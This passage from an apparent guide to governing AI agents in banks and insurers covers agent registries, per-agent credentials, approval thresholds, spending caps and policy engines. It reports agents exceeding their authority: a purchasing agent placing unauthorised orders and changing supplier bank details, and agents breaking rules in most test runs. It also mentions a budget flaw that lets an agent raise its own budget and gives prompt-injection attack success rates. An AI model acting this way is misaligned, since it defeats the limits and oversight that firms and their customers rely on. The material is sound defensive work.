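| Autonomy limit | Up to $200 alone; above $200 and up to $500 with approval; nothing larger |
| Credential | Issued to this agent only; expires after one hour |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or limit change |

The owner has to be a person, because a team mailbox leaves nobody answerable when the agent pays the wrong customers. Recording the purpose matters because another team may want to use the agent for something else. BCG describes cases where this happens and nobody has reviewed the agent's permissions for the new use.

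*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends recording code and model versions so that a firm can tell which versions an agent was running when it behaved a certain way. If wrong refunds double on a Tuesday, Brandt can see whether the supplier changed the model on Monday. BCG would also have the registry track each agent's spending on model use and cut the agent off at a limit, which would help catch one stuck in a loop.

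A review date has little effect unless something happens when it passes. The bank could have the control plane stop renewing an agent's credential if its review is overdue, so that the agent stops working within the hour. The enforcement point should read the agent's tools and limit directly from its registry entry. If engineers copy them by hand into a separate system, the registry will soon no longer describe the agent accurately.

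### Why each agent needs its own identity

A service account is a login that belongs to a program. Reusing an existing one is the quickest way to connect a new agent. Suppose the bank runs its refund agent, an address-change agent and a reporting agent under one account. The account needs permission to pay refunds, edit addresses and read every transaction, so each agent can do all three. If one of them changes an address incorrectly, the log shows only the account, not which agent made the change. If the bank disables the account to stop one agent, the other two also stop.

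Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an old service account with broad permissions and names nobody as responsible for it. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened on its own.

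NIST argues that shared credentials are most harmful where a firm must be able to prove who did something, such as in financial transactions and the sharing of health information. The same problem arises when an agent uses an employee's login, since the log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee, who may never have seen them. GitHub, the software development platform, separates the two in its audit log. According to GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview*, one field marks the actor as an agent and others identify the user it was acting for, who is the first link in the delegation chain.

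A separate identity is of limited use if its credential is a permanent key. NIST points out that such keys don't prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and that they are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. It accepts a narrowly scoped service account for low-risk work, such as looking up answers to common questions, but wants even the agents doing that work to be registered.

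### MoonPay's rollout

MoonPay is a payments company that moves money between ordinary currencies and digital assets for more than 30 million customers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, from September 2026, describes how MoonPay brought its employees' AI tools under one control plane. MoonPay wrote the account with its supplier, Speakeasy, a foundation member that has a longer version on its own site. Both companies have an interest in the project looking successful.

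MoonPay's security team first used controls in the web browser, the usual way to supervise staff who use AI. Employees then started connecting AI assistants directly to messaging, email, calendars and office software through MCP. This let the assistants send messages and change records, which the browser controls could not detect. The team had approved the AI tools but had no reliable list of the tool servers that employees were running and no record of what agents did through them.

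MoonPay's team wanted one product that covered Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini and could block unapproved tool servers. Speakeasy says most of the other vendors were still selling plans for a product. MoonPay tested Speakeasy's control plane for 30 days against criteria written beforehand. The control plane had to work with both coding and desktop tools, detect personal, card and health data accurately, and enforce rules on MCP connections. It also had to use the company's existing sign-in system and export its audit trail to the security team's monitoring software.

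A gateway sits between the AI tools and the tool servers. When an employee's assistant requests a connection, the gateway identifies the employee through Okta, MoonPay's identity provider, as Speakeasy's *MCP Gateway* explains. It also checks that the assistant is on a list of approved clients. Permissions depend on the server, the tool and the employee's team, so one team's assistant might only read from a system that another team's can also write to. The gateway blocks unapproved servers by default and logs the user, the prompt, the tool call and the result. Other rules scan for card data, passwords, malicious instructions and destructive commands. Administrators can first run these rules in a log-only mode to learn what normal use looks like before blocking anything.

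The September account reports more than 200 tool servers under the gateway and more than 60,000 agent sessions to date, across more than 5,000 connections. Speakeasy has not been consistent about the number of sessions, since *Your security policy applied to every agent* gives 60,000 as a weekly figure for October. Both figures could be right if use grew very fast.

Either way, these figures measure coverage. Neither account gives the number of servers, out of the 200, that were new to the security team, or how many calls the gateway blocked and how many it blocked wrongly. Both also list detection and response policies as part of the next phase, so the evidence is better for the inventory and logging than for enforcement. The tools were mainly assistants working for employees, and a bank whose agents pay customers directly would face larger losses from each mistake. It could still follow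 the same order, starting with log-only rules, but it should block unauthorised payments from the first day.

### The agents' vendor, an independent supplier or an in-house team

MoonPay bought a gateway from an independent supplier instead of building one itself or relying on the controls that came with each AI tool.

The vendor of an agent has the deepest access to it. GitHub's control plane, for example, shows administrators every agent session across the company in the last 24 hours and lets them lock the files that define custom agents. GitHub can offer this because the agents work inside its own product. An independent supplier depends on whatever access the vendor provides. Speakeasy covers coding agents through hooks, points where an agent's software lets outside code inspect an action. For web assistants, it needs an administrator to make the gateway the only route to tools. If a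 vendor removes a hook or adds a built-in tool that bypasses the gateway, the supplier's coverage has a gap until it adapts.

The main argument for independence is that a supplier should not certify itself. If an examiner asks whether the refund agent stayed within its limits, the evidence shouldn't come solely from the company that sold the agent and would lose business if it hadn't. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) makes this argument mostly about AI laboratories, and concludes that the decision to call a system safe needs independent oversight with enforcement power. Fiddler applies the argument to control planes, saying that the platforms that build and run agents cannot own the layer that governs them. Fiddler sells an independent control plane, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. Its own customers face a smaller version of that conflict, since Fiddler has no more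 reason than any other supplier to report that its product missed something.

Independence is also practical, because a firm with agents from five vendors would otherwise need five control planes, with the duplicated rules and logs described earlier. Some large vendors, including Salesforce with Agent Fabric, now offer to cover their competitors' agents too. Ashley (2026), in *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane*, judged Salesforce's claim real for discovering agents but treated enforcement as still to be tested. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), which assessed 23 products from public evidence, draws the same distinction across the market. One product may list AI throughout a company yet control only part of it, while another blocks tool calls reliably but holds little information about the business rule behind the block. A buyer can test enforcement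 during a trial by asking the supplier to block one specific action by a competitor's agent.

Building in-house usually means combining other companies' products. BCG describes a biopharmaceutical company with hundreds of agents on several platforms, each with its own controls. A small team under the head of enterprise architecture chose tools from the market and planned a twelve-month move to a common system, starting with the most critical platforms, which were also the most resistant to central control. BCG, which sells advice on such projects, concluded that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a central team with authority over the platforms. An in-house team must also keep up with changing standards. When MCP replaced its method of registering AI clients, Speakeasy moved MoonPay to the new one, which MoonPay's engineers would otherwise have had to do themselves.

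A regulated firm with several vendors is probably best off using each vendor's controls for what happens inside that vendor's product, and keeping the registry, the rules and a copy of the log in a system the vendor doesn't run. A firm with only one vendor gains less from a second product. It could get much of the benefit by exporting the log and having it checked by risk staff who don't report to the agents' owners.

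### Open standards and their gaps

Whichever option a firm chooses, open standards make it easier to change supplier later. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list several that could apply to agents, most of them older than agents. Their roles are easiest to see in a single refund:

- SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, gives the refund agent a cryptographic identity.
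- OAuth 2.0 supplies the token that sets out what the agent may do, and OpenID Connect can add verified information about the user.
- MCP carries the tool call to the payment system and relies on OAuth for permission.
- SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, can remove the agent's identity from each of them when the bank retires it.

NIST's later post adds AuthZEN, a common way for an enforcement point to request a decision from a policy engine. The main standard for activity records is OpenTelemetry, which engineers already use to trace what software does. Google's A2A protocol covers agents that pass work to other agents.

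Forrester found three gaps in early 2026. First, OpenTelemetry's format for recording AI activity was still experimental, and it described technical events without their business context. A record of the refund could show that the payment tool ran and how long it took, but had no standard place for the $200 limit or the agent's owner. Second, agents lack the portable identity mentioned earlier. Forrester considers this gap the most serious because the other two depend on it. Third, there is no common format for rule changes or warnings. If a workflow product detects that the refund agent is behaving strangely, for instance, it can't send the control plane a standard message to suspend the agent.

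These gaps won't close quickly. NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), but the demonstration project it proposed was still being planned in November. New proposals also keep arriving, such as *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an experimental draft from October for a federated registry of agent identities. A firm buying now should require the supplier to support the established standards and to use a documented format for exporting the whole registry and log.

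### What centralising puts at risk

A shared control plane that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If ten departments ran separate, equally reliable control planes, each would have just as much downtime, but usually at different times, and staff could cover for one department's agents by hand. When a shared control plane fails, all ten departments lose their agents at once, and there may not be enough staff to cover. The firm therefore needs a backup control plane that can take over, and a list of the work that people must do first if both fail.

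A stolen administrator account is worse, because the control plane keeps running and enforces the thief's rules. An attacker could raise the refund limit from $200 to $20,000, add a payment tool to the reporting agent, or register his own agent. He may not need the password. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that access tokens can let a single sign-in open several systems, and that attackers can bypass authentication when those tokens are poorly protected.

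Government cybersecurity agencies still favour central decisions. In guidance quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, they call for "centralized policy decision points for each action". They also warn that lapses in managing agents' privileges can make the effect of a faulty agent catastrophic instead of minor.

The firm can limit what one account can do by requiring a second administrator to approve any change to a limit, and by giving separate people control of the registry, the rules and the log. It can also keep some limits outside the control plane. The Coalition for Secure AI wants permissions checked at the final tool as well as at the gateway. If the payment system itself refuses any refund above $500 from card-refunds-01, the attacker's $20,000 limit has no effect, although he can still take $500 at a time until someone notices.

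### Testing the registry with ten credentials

The Coalition for Secure AI says a firm must be able to show on demand which agents existed, what they were allowed to do and what they did. To check whether its registry is good enough to start doing this, a firm can pick ten live agent credentials at random and trace each to a registry entry and a named owner.

The sample of credentials must come from the identity provider, the cloud accounts and the business systems, because credentials picked from the registry would all have entries. For each one, the tester finds the registry entry, checks that the credential opens only the tools listed there, and calls the owner to ask what the agent does. The credential fails if it has no entry, if it opens tools that aren't listed, or if the owner has left the firm or doesn't recognise the agent.

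Ten passes are weak evidence, because a sample of ten would miss the problem about 35 percent of the time even if one credential in ten were untraceable. It takes 59 passes in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in twenty would fail. A single failure is more informative. If nobody can explain a live credential, the firm should suspend it unless stopping the agent might harm customers. It should then look for others issued in the same way.

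## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

The refund agent may pay up to $200 alone because someone at the bank chose that limit. Someone has to make a similar choice for every other action an agent can take, and many of those actions, such as reading a medical record, involve no dollar amount. A firm therefore has to sort its agents' actions before it can set sensible limits on them.

### Sorting actions

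A firm should sort actions rather than agents, since the same agent may both look up fees and close accounts. Four questions are enough for a first pass. How large a loss could a mistake cause? Can anyone reverse the action? Does it expose sensitive data? Does it affect a person's rights, for example to credit or medical care? Based on the answers, the firm forbids the action, requires approval first, allows it but reviews a sample of cases, or simply allows it.

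| Action | What decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the complaining customer's own fees | Changes nothing, and the data stay within the case | Allowed |
| Refund up to $200 | Small loss, often recoverable | Allowed with sampling review |
| Refund above $200 and up to $500 | Larger loss | Approval first |
| Change the address for a replacement card | No direct loss, but a thief could use the card | Approval first |
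| Refuse a scan as medically unnecessary in California | The patient's access to care, and state law | Approval first, with a clinician making the decision |
| Permanently delete a patient's record | Nobody can reverse it | Forbidden |
| Raise its own autonomy limit | Undermines the other controls | Forbidden |

Each action should get the strictest outcome that any of the four answers requires. An average of the four scores could make sending a patient's test results to the wrong person look fairly safe, because the mistake may cost the hospital little money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a method for testing software that reads invoices and bank statements. It proves that, whatever the weights, one system can have a better average than another and still be worse on the measure that matters most. The paper recommends separate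 limits on critical errors, which good scores elsewhere can't offset.

Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests before letting an agent handle them. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible, but the group includes requests for system access. That makes the classification doubtful, because withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone read in the meantime.

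### When approval is worth its cost

For actions with a measurable loss, a short calculation shows when approval pays. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *k* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the bank pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *k*)*L* through the errors that the reviewer misses. Approval therefore pays when

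*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent gets 0.5 percent of refunds wrong, a reviewer catches 70 percent of the wrong ones, and each review costs $6. Requiring approval saves money only if a mistake would cost more than $6 ÷ (0.005 × 0.7), or about $1,714. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives the same condition in different notation. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler one that assumes the reviewer catches every error, which would lower the threshold to $1,200.

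The threshold depends heavily on the error rate and the catch rate, as these figures for a $6 review show.

| Error rate | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,714 | $3,429 |
| 1% | $857 | $1,714 |
| 5% | $171 | $343 |

The bank's $200 limit looks much too low given the numbers in the first row. Reviewing a $300 refund would cost $6 and prevent an expected loss of about $1.05. A $200 limit makes financial sense only if the agent gets more than about 4 percent of refunds wrong, or if the bank doesn't yet know the error rate. An unknown error rate is a good reason for the limit when the agent is new, but a poor one after a year of use.

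The bank also has to allow for a catch rate that changes with the reviewer's workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive. In that model, the best threshold depends on the workload it creates. If the bank lowers its limit and the extra cases halve the catch rate, the smallest loss that justifies the cost of approval doubles.

Errors that spread, by contrast, justify more review. Darapaneni and colleagues write the cost per action as *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from one of those actions, and *β* measures how far errors carry over into later actions. If errors don't carry over, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether *h* exceeds *c*. If they do, it may be to review only some actions.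 In the paper's examples, that means reviewing about a fifth of actions when the harm is around a third of the cost of a review, and almost all of them when the harm is four fifths of it. These figures come from assumed parameters, but the reasoning applies to the bank. A wrong address that three other agents will use tomorrow deserves more review than an equally costly mistake that affects nothing else.

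The error rate should come from checked samples of the agent's work, because models are unreliable at deciding when to hand over to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and let each model act on its answer or escalate it. They estimated how accurate a prediction had to be for each model to escalate only half the time. The figure was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A firm that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could therefore multiply its reviewers' workload without changing any of its rules. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition tested.

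These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers trained one of them to apply the cost rule almost perfectly. But the model had to be given the likely accuracy of its prediction. Once a bank has that figure, the policy engine can do the calculation without the model.

### When the calculation doesn't decide

The law overrides this calculation. A Californian insurer can't let an agent refuse care on medical grounds, however rarely the agent makes mistakes, and a cautious insurer in Texas would forbid the action altogether.

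The calculation also fails when someone else bears the loss. Wrongly refusing a scan might save the insurer $800 and seriously harm the patient's health. If *L* includes only the insurer's money, the mistake counts as a gain, and the formula would never justify review.

Irreversible actions that could cause very large losses are a third exception. Suppose an agent gets one in ten million transfers wrong and is about to send $40 million. With the same reviewer, the expected saving from a review is $2.80, so under the formula a $6 check isn't worth its cost. Most treasurers would rightly want the check anyway. Errors on small refunds average out over thousands of payments, but one error of this size could bankrupt a small bank. Also, nobody could have tested the agent enough to know that its error rate is that low.

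*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this exception in its rule. The agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. However, the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so the refund agent, which replies to every customer, would escalate every case. A workable version would require approval only for actions that could cause serious and permanent harm, and would make other actions easier to reverse. For example, the bank could hold each refund for an hour so that an operator who notices a mistake can cancel it.

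### Why a limit on single actions fails

If the bank accepts the calculation and lets the agent pay up to $500 alone, the problem with the five $180 refunds described earlier becomes more expensive. Forty refunds of $490 would each pass and together cost $19,600. Checking each refund more accurately wouldn't help, because every refund is within the limit.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this a cumulative sum violation and compare it with structuring, in which people split a transaction to avoid a rule about large ones. In their example, a purchasing agent has a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. If the engine checks only single purchases, it doesn't enforce the daily limit.

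The fix is a cap on the running total, and the bank must choose what that total covers. A cap of $1,000 per customer per month would stop the forty refunds at the third if they all went to one person. It would stop none of them if they went to forty people, so the bank would then need a cap on the agent as a whole. That cap must leave room for normal payouts. If the agent pays out $20,000 on a normal day and the daily cap is $30,000, about $10,000 of the $19,600 could still get through. A limit on the number of refunds just under $500 would catch the pattern sooner. Kurady and colleagues add that cumulative caps fail when the system doesn't recognise that several accounts belong to one person, since each account then gets its own allowance.

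A cap is easier to set when the right total is known beforehand. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a cap on the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin.

Delegation can also let agents exceed a spending cap. If an agent with $1,000 left to spend passes work to two others and each receives the same $1,000 allowance, the three can spend $3,000. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, prevents this by subtracting any amount an agent gives another from its own budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another a negative allowance. The next release fixed this, but the flaw shows why a firm should test its caps with invalid values as well as large ones.

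The single-action limit remains necessary. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a monitor that adds up spending after each call can stop later calls, but it cannot prevent a single call from exceeding the whole budget.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, measured how much limits on totals add to limits on single actions. They tested agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 53.7 percent of the time with no defence. Limits on single actions, taken from the user's request, reduced this to 22.4 percent, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1 percent. On a set of telecoms tasks from a second benchmark, limits on totals helped much less, cutting the rate from 17.2 to 14.7 percent. Such limits can only stop attacks that need many actions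 or large sums, so they cannot stop an agent from sending a customer's password in a single email.

Du and colleagues also set limits that no user had asked for. They measured the number of tool calls, the number of actions that changed something, and the amount of text in past runs of similar tasks, then set each limit at a level that 95 percent of those runs stayed within. An agent that exceeded a limit had to reconsider its next step. With these limits and a list of permitted tools, the attack success rate on AgentDyn fell to 1.4 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 68.3 to 63.3 percent. A bank could also set its limits from past logs, if those logs don't already contain the fraud it wants to stop.

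### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some rules depend on the order of steps as well as on totals. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. An agent reads the first document, finds $210,000 and passes the account. A second document then adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run and the insurer sends a quote without a manager's review. Repeating the check on the final figures just before the quote goes out would prevent this.

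A harder case arises when agents change the number that the check depends on. Suppose an account with three or more serious exceptions must go to a senior underwriter, and the first agent finds four. A later step removes one exception because two addresses are the same building, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The final check counts one exception and lets the account through. Each decision was defensible, but together they let the account skip senior review, which none of these steps had the authority to decide. Kurady and colleagues recommend recounting the exceptions from the original evidence. Most of them work for RunCtrl, a vendor, and their cases are illustrations rather than real incidents.

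*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, offers a formal way to write such rules. A path is the sequence of steps that an agent has taken on a task, with the input and output of each. A policy is a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* stands for the agent's registered details, *P* for its path so far, and *s*\* for the action it proposes. Σ is the shared state, which holds facts the policy engine keeps about all agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. It must give the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

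Different rules need different inputs. A list of permitted tools uses only *A* and the type of action in *s*\*. A limit on single refunds also uses the amount in *s*\*. A rule that an agent must obtain approval before it sends anything outside the firm needs *P* to check whether approval has been given. A monthly cap per customer needs Σ, since the refunds may belong to different tasks and running values that start from zero with each task can't track the monthly total.

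With Σ, the engine can also enforce barriers between departments. Suppose a bank's advisory agent has read confidential documents about a takeover and then tries to pass work to an agent on the trading desk. Each agent is acting within its permissions, and nothing in the trading agent's path is suspicious. But Σ records what the advisory agent has read, so the policy returns 1 and the engine can block the request.

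Most practical policies return only 0 or 1, but some return values in between. One example in the paper gives a higher score for sending data outside the firm the more sensitive the data that the agent has handled. The engine combines the scores as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

and lets the action pass, pauses it or blocks it, depending on *v*. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine could block an action to which no single policy strongly objects. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so two that react to the same fact count it twice.

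The firm is supposed to set these thresholds so that the expected number of violations stays within a risk budget. That requires scores that are real probabilities, and the paper calls producing them its central open problem. It reports no experiments. It does describe a product from a company where two of its authors work, but that product's scores only indicate severity. For payments, a bank is better off with policies that return 0 or 1, because it can predict their combined effect.

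Shared totals can also lag behind events. If a customer has received $900 against a cap of $1,000, and two agents each propose a $90 refund at the same time, the engine may check both requests against the old total and approve them, bringing the customer's total to $1,080. For money, the engine should reserve the first $90 before it evaluates the second request, even if this makes the second agent wait.

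### VeriWeave Govern's decision rule

Rules that return clear answers can still conflict. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) resolves conflicts with a fixed ranking in which deny outranks review and review outranks allow. Of the four outcomes above, deny corresponds to forbidden, review to approval first, and allow to the other two, because sampling happens after the action.

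A request *x* contains the agent's identity, the operation, the resource it affects, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time. *Q*(*x*) is the set of rules that match the request. *G*(*x*) is 1 if all the evidence those rules require is present and acceptable, and 0 if it isn't. The decision *D*(*x*) then follows in two steps:

- *U*(*x*) = 1 if any rule in *Q*(*x*) says review, or *G*(*x*) = 0, or *Q*(*x*) is empty. Otherwise *U*(*x*) = 0.
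- *D*(*x*) = deny if any rule in *Q*(*x*) says deny. Otherwise *D*(*x*) = review if *U*(*x*) = 1, and allow if *U*(*x*) = 0.

A $150 refund at a bank might be subject to three rules. The first allows refunds of up to $200 if the request includes both fee entries from the bank's ledger. The second requires review of refunds to accounts less than 30 days old. The third denies refunds to any account the fraud team has frozen.

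The customer's account is two years old and isn't frozen, so only the first rule matches. If the agent has attached both ledger entries, *G*(*x*) is 1 and *U*(*x*) is 0, so the engine allows the refund. If it has attached only the customer's email about a double charge, *G*(*x*) is 0, so the refund goes to review. If the fraud team has frozen the account, the engine denies the refund whatever evidence the agent attaches. If the agent proposes to waive next year's fees, which no rule covers, *Q*(*x*) is empty, so a person decides.

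Sending unknown actions to review suits agents, which may attempt things nobody anticipated. Denying these actions automatically would block useful work, while permitting them automatically would let agents do anything the rules don't cover. The order of the rules makes no difference, so an engineer who rearranges the file can't accidentally let a permission override a prohibition.

More evidence of one type doesn't make up for a missing type, so ten emails from the customer can't replace a ledger entry. VeriWeave scores each item on features such as its source, date and signature, and accepts only items that score above a threshold. A passing score doesn't authorise the action. For example, a change to a live computer system can have an approved ticket, test results and a plan for undoing it and still go to review because the rule requires a person to accept responsibility.

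### What the tests of VeriWeave show

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built GovernBench, a benchmark in which a program generates requests and the correct decision for each. They ran it 30 times with 2,000 cases each, covering areas such as healthcare and financial services. Some cases included attacks, such as forged signatures or a flood of weak documents. VeriWeave's accuracy was 0.9888, and none of its roughly 670 errors in 60,000 cases allowed a request that should have been denied or sent to review. Ordinary role-based access control, which grants permissions according to a user's job, scored 0.5864 and wrongly allowed many requests. It was bound to do badly because it had no way to request evidence or a review.

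The researchers then removed one control at a time.

| Control removed | Accuracy | Wrongly allowed, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.88% | 0% |
| Check for required evidence | 71.27% | 28.73% |
| Deny outranks other rules | 76.75% | 21.15% |
| Review of unknown actions | 86.04% | 12.84% |
| Human review | 89.98% | 8.90% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 91.55% | 6.65% |
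| Check for contradictory evidence | 98.80% | 0.08% |

The same ideas about evidence and review shaped both VeriWeave and the benchmark's correct answers, so this table is not a reliable ranking of the controls a bank needs most. Removing the evidence check causes errors wherever the generator made evidence decisive, so the 28.73 percent mostly reflects how often the generator did that. Contradictory documents may be rare in a bank's tests but appear every day in its fraud investigations.

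A synthetic benchmark is good for finding faults in software. It can test whether the engine applies its rules consistently over thousands of combinations, and whether each control does something the others don't. But it can't show whether the rules are right, or how often real agents will propose actions the rules don't cover.

The second test came closer to measuring whether the rules were right. The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people judged them independently without seeing any system's answers. They agreed on every case, allowing 80, sending 20 for review and denying 50. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched their judgments in 97.3 percent of cases. VeriWeave matched them in 80 percent, as did Cedar and Open Policy Agent, another widely used policy engine.

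All 30 of VeriWeave's errors were requests it sent to review that the judges would have allowed. That is more than a third of the 80 allowable requests, and at $6 per review, errors at this rate would soon become expensive. Gemma made one error of this kind and sent three requests to review that it should have denied. The paper gives Gemma a false-review rate of 0.0267, which counts all four errors, but only the first fits the paper's definition, so the rate should be 0.0067.

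This is weaker evidence for letting a language model decide than it looks. The three rule engines made the same number of errors, all of the same kind, because they applied equivalent rules, which the researchers had written more cautiously than the judges would have liked. A firm could fix those errors by changing the rules. The researchers also didn't test Gemma on GovernBench's attacks, where someone tries to obtain a wrong decision. And the two judges agreed on all 150 cases, so the cases were probably fairly clear.

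None of the four systems allowed a request that the judges would have stopped, but only 70 of the requests could have produced that error. With no errors in 70 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent at 95 percent confidence. A firm could reasonably use a model to find rules that are too strict. If the model keeps recommending "allow" where the engine returns "review", someone should check the rule, while the engine continues to make the decisions.

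### Widening and withdrawing limits

A limit should change when evidence about the agent changes, and the bank should decide beforehand how much evidence it needs. Suppose it will raise the refund limit only when it is 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.5 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the required number of checked cases with no errors as log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.005), which comes to 598. If reviewers check 40 of the agent's 2,000 weekly refunds, reaching that number takes about 15 weeks. For an error rate below 0.1 percent, the bank would need nearly 3,000 checked cases with no errors.

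This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If 500 of the 598 refunds concern the same monthly fee, they provide little evidence about foreign-exchange charges. Nor do they provide much evidence about larger refunds, which may involve more complicated complaints. The best evidence for raising a $200 limit comes from the refunds between $200 and $500 that supervisors have already reviewed.

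Organizations can let a new agent do more on its own in stages. First the agent proposes actions without carrying them out, and staff compare them with what people did. Then a person approves each action, and later the agent handles a narrow class of actions alone. Utah's pilot of an agent that prescribes acne treatments loosens oversight in a similar way.

Withdrawing an agent's permission should take less evidence than widening it, because a delay in lowering a limit loses money, while a delay in raising one mostly takes up reviewers' time. The bank could automatically return the limit to $200 whenever a weekly sample of 40 contains two or more errors. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2 percent of weeks, or about once a year. One case of serious harm, such as sending a patient's records to a stranger, should be enough to withdraw permission.

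The bank should also reconsider what the agent may do alone whenever the agent changes. The 598 clean refunds came from a specific model, instructions and tools. If the supplier replaces release 4.1 with 4.2, those refunds are evidence about an agent the bank no longer runs. The bank could lower the limit until it has completed a new sample. For a minor update, it could instead run both versions on the same complaints and compare their decisions.

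### Testing a rule change on past cases

Before changing a rule, the bank can apply the new version to old requests and list every decision that would differ. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend examining the requests that would be newly allowed, reviewed or denied. This is more informative than comparing the wording of the two versions, because a small edit can affect thousands of requests.

Suppose the bank wants to raise the limit from $200 to $500. In the past quarter, supervisors reviewed 1,300 refunds in that range and correctly rejected 26, worth $340 on average. At $6 per review, dropping the reviews would have saved $7,800 but let through $8,840 in bad refunds, so the bank would have lost $1,040. Bad refunds that the supervisors missed don't affect the comparison, because the bank pays them under either limit.

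Splitting the refunds by amount gives a better answer. Suppose 800 of them were for $300 or less, and supervisors rejected eight of those, worth $250 on average. Skipping these reviews would have saved the bank $4,800 in review costs and lost it $2,000. The other 500 included 18 rejections worth $380 on average, so skipping those reviews would have saved $3,000 and lost $6,840. The bank should raise the limit to $300 for now.

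Past cases can't show how people and agents will react to a new rule. Once customers learn that the bank pays claims under $300 without review, more of them may claim $290. An agent may also behave differently when a rule blocks its usual route. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore recommends running new policies in a log-only mode first. But log-only mode can't test how customers will respond to a higher limit, because they won't respond until the bank starts paying. The bank could apply the $300 limit to a random tenth of its customers and compare their claims with everyone else's before extending it.

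## Checking each action before it runs

The limits in the previous section work only if something stops the agent from exceeding them. A bank could write "never refund more than $500" into the refund agent's instructions, but the model might not follow them. The bank could also have software check each tool call before it runs, so that a $600 refund request fails whatever the model decides. This works only if every refund has to pass the check.

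### Why instructions are not enough

A model receives its instructions as text, along with the customer's message and anything else it has read, and it doesn't always follow those instructions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on risky tasks. Agents with no policy in their prompts broke the organisation's rules in 286 of 300 runs. Adding the rules to the prompt reduced that to 122, but the prompts still left out some of the facts needed to apply them. For example, a model can't follow the rule "do not send client files to contractors" without information that the recipient is a contractor. A policy engine can look up the recipient's status before deciding whether to allow the action.

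*SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that plan responses to security incidents and found that models from different providers broke the same written rules at different rates. A bank that relies on instructions may therefore change how often its agent breaks the rules when it changes supplier. In the study, a fixed check on the models' proposals brought all the rates close to zero.

These violations are easy to overlook. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in 78 percent of a low-cost agent's failures, the agent left wrong data behind and no tool reported an error. The researchers added checks that compared each proposed change with the current database before allowing it. The checks helped where tools carried out any well-formed request, but added little in a retail system that already enforced its own rules.

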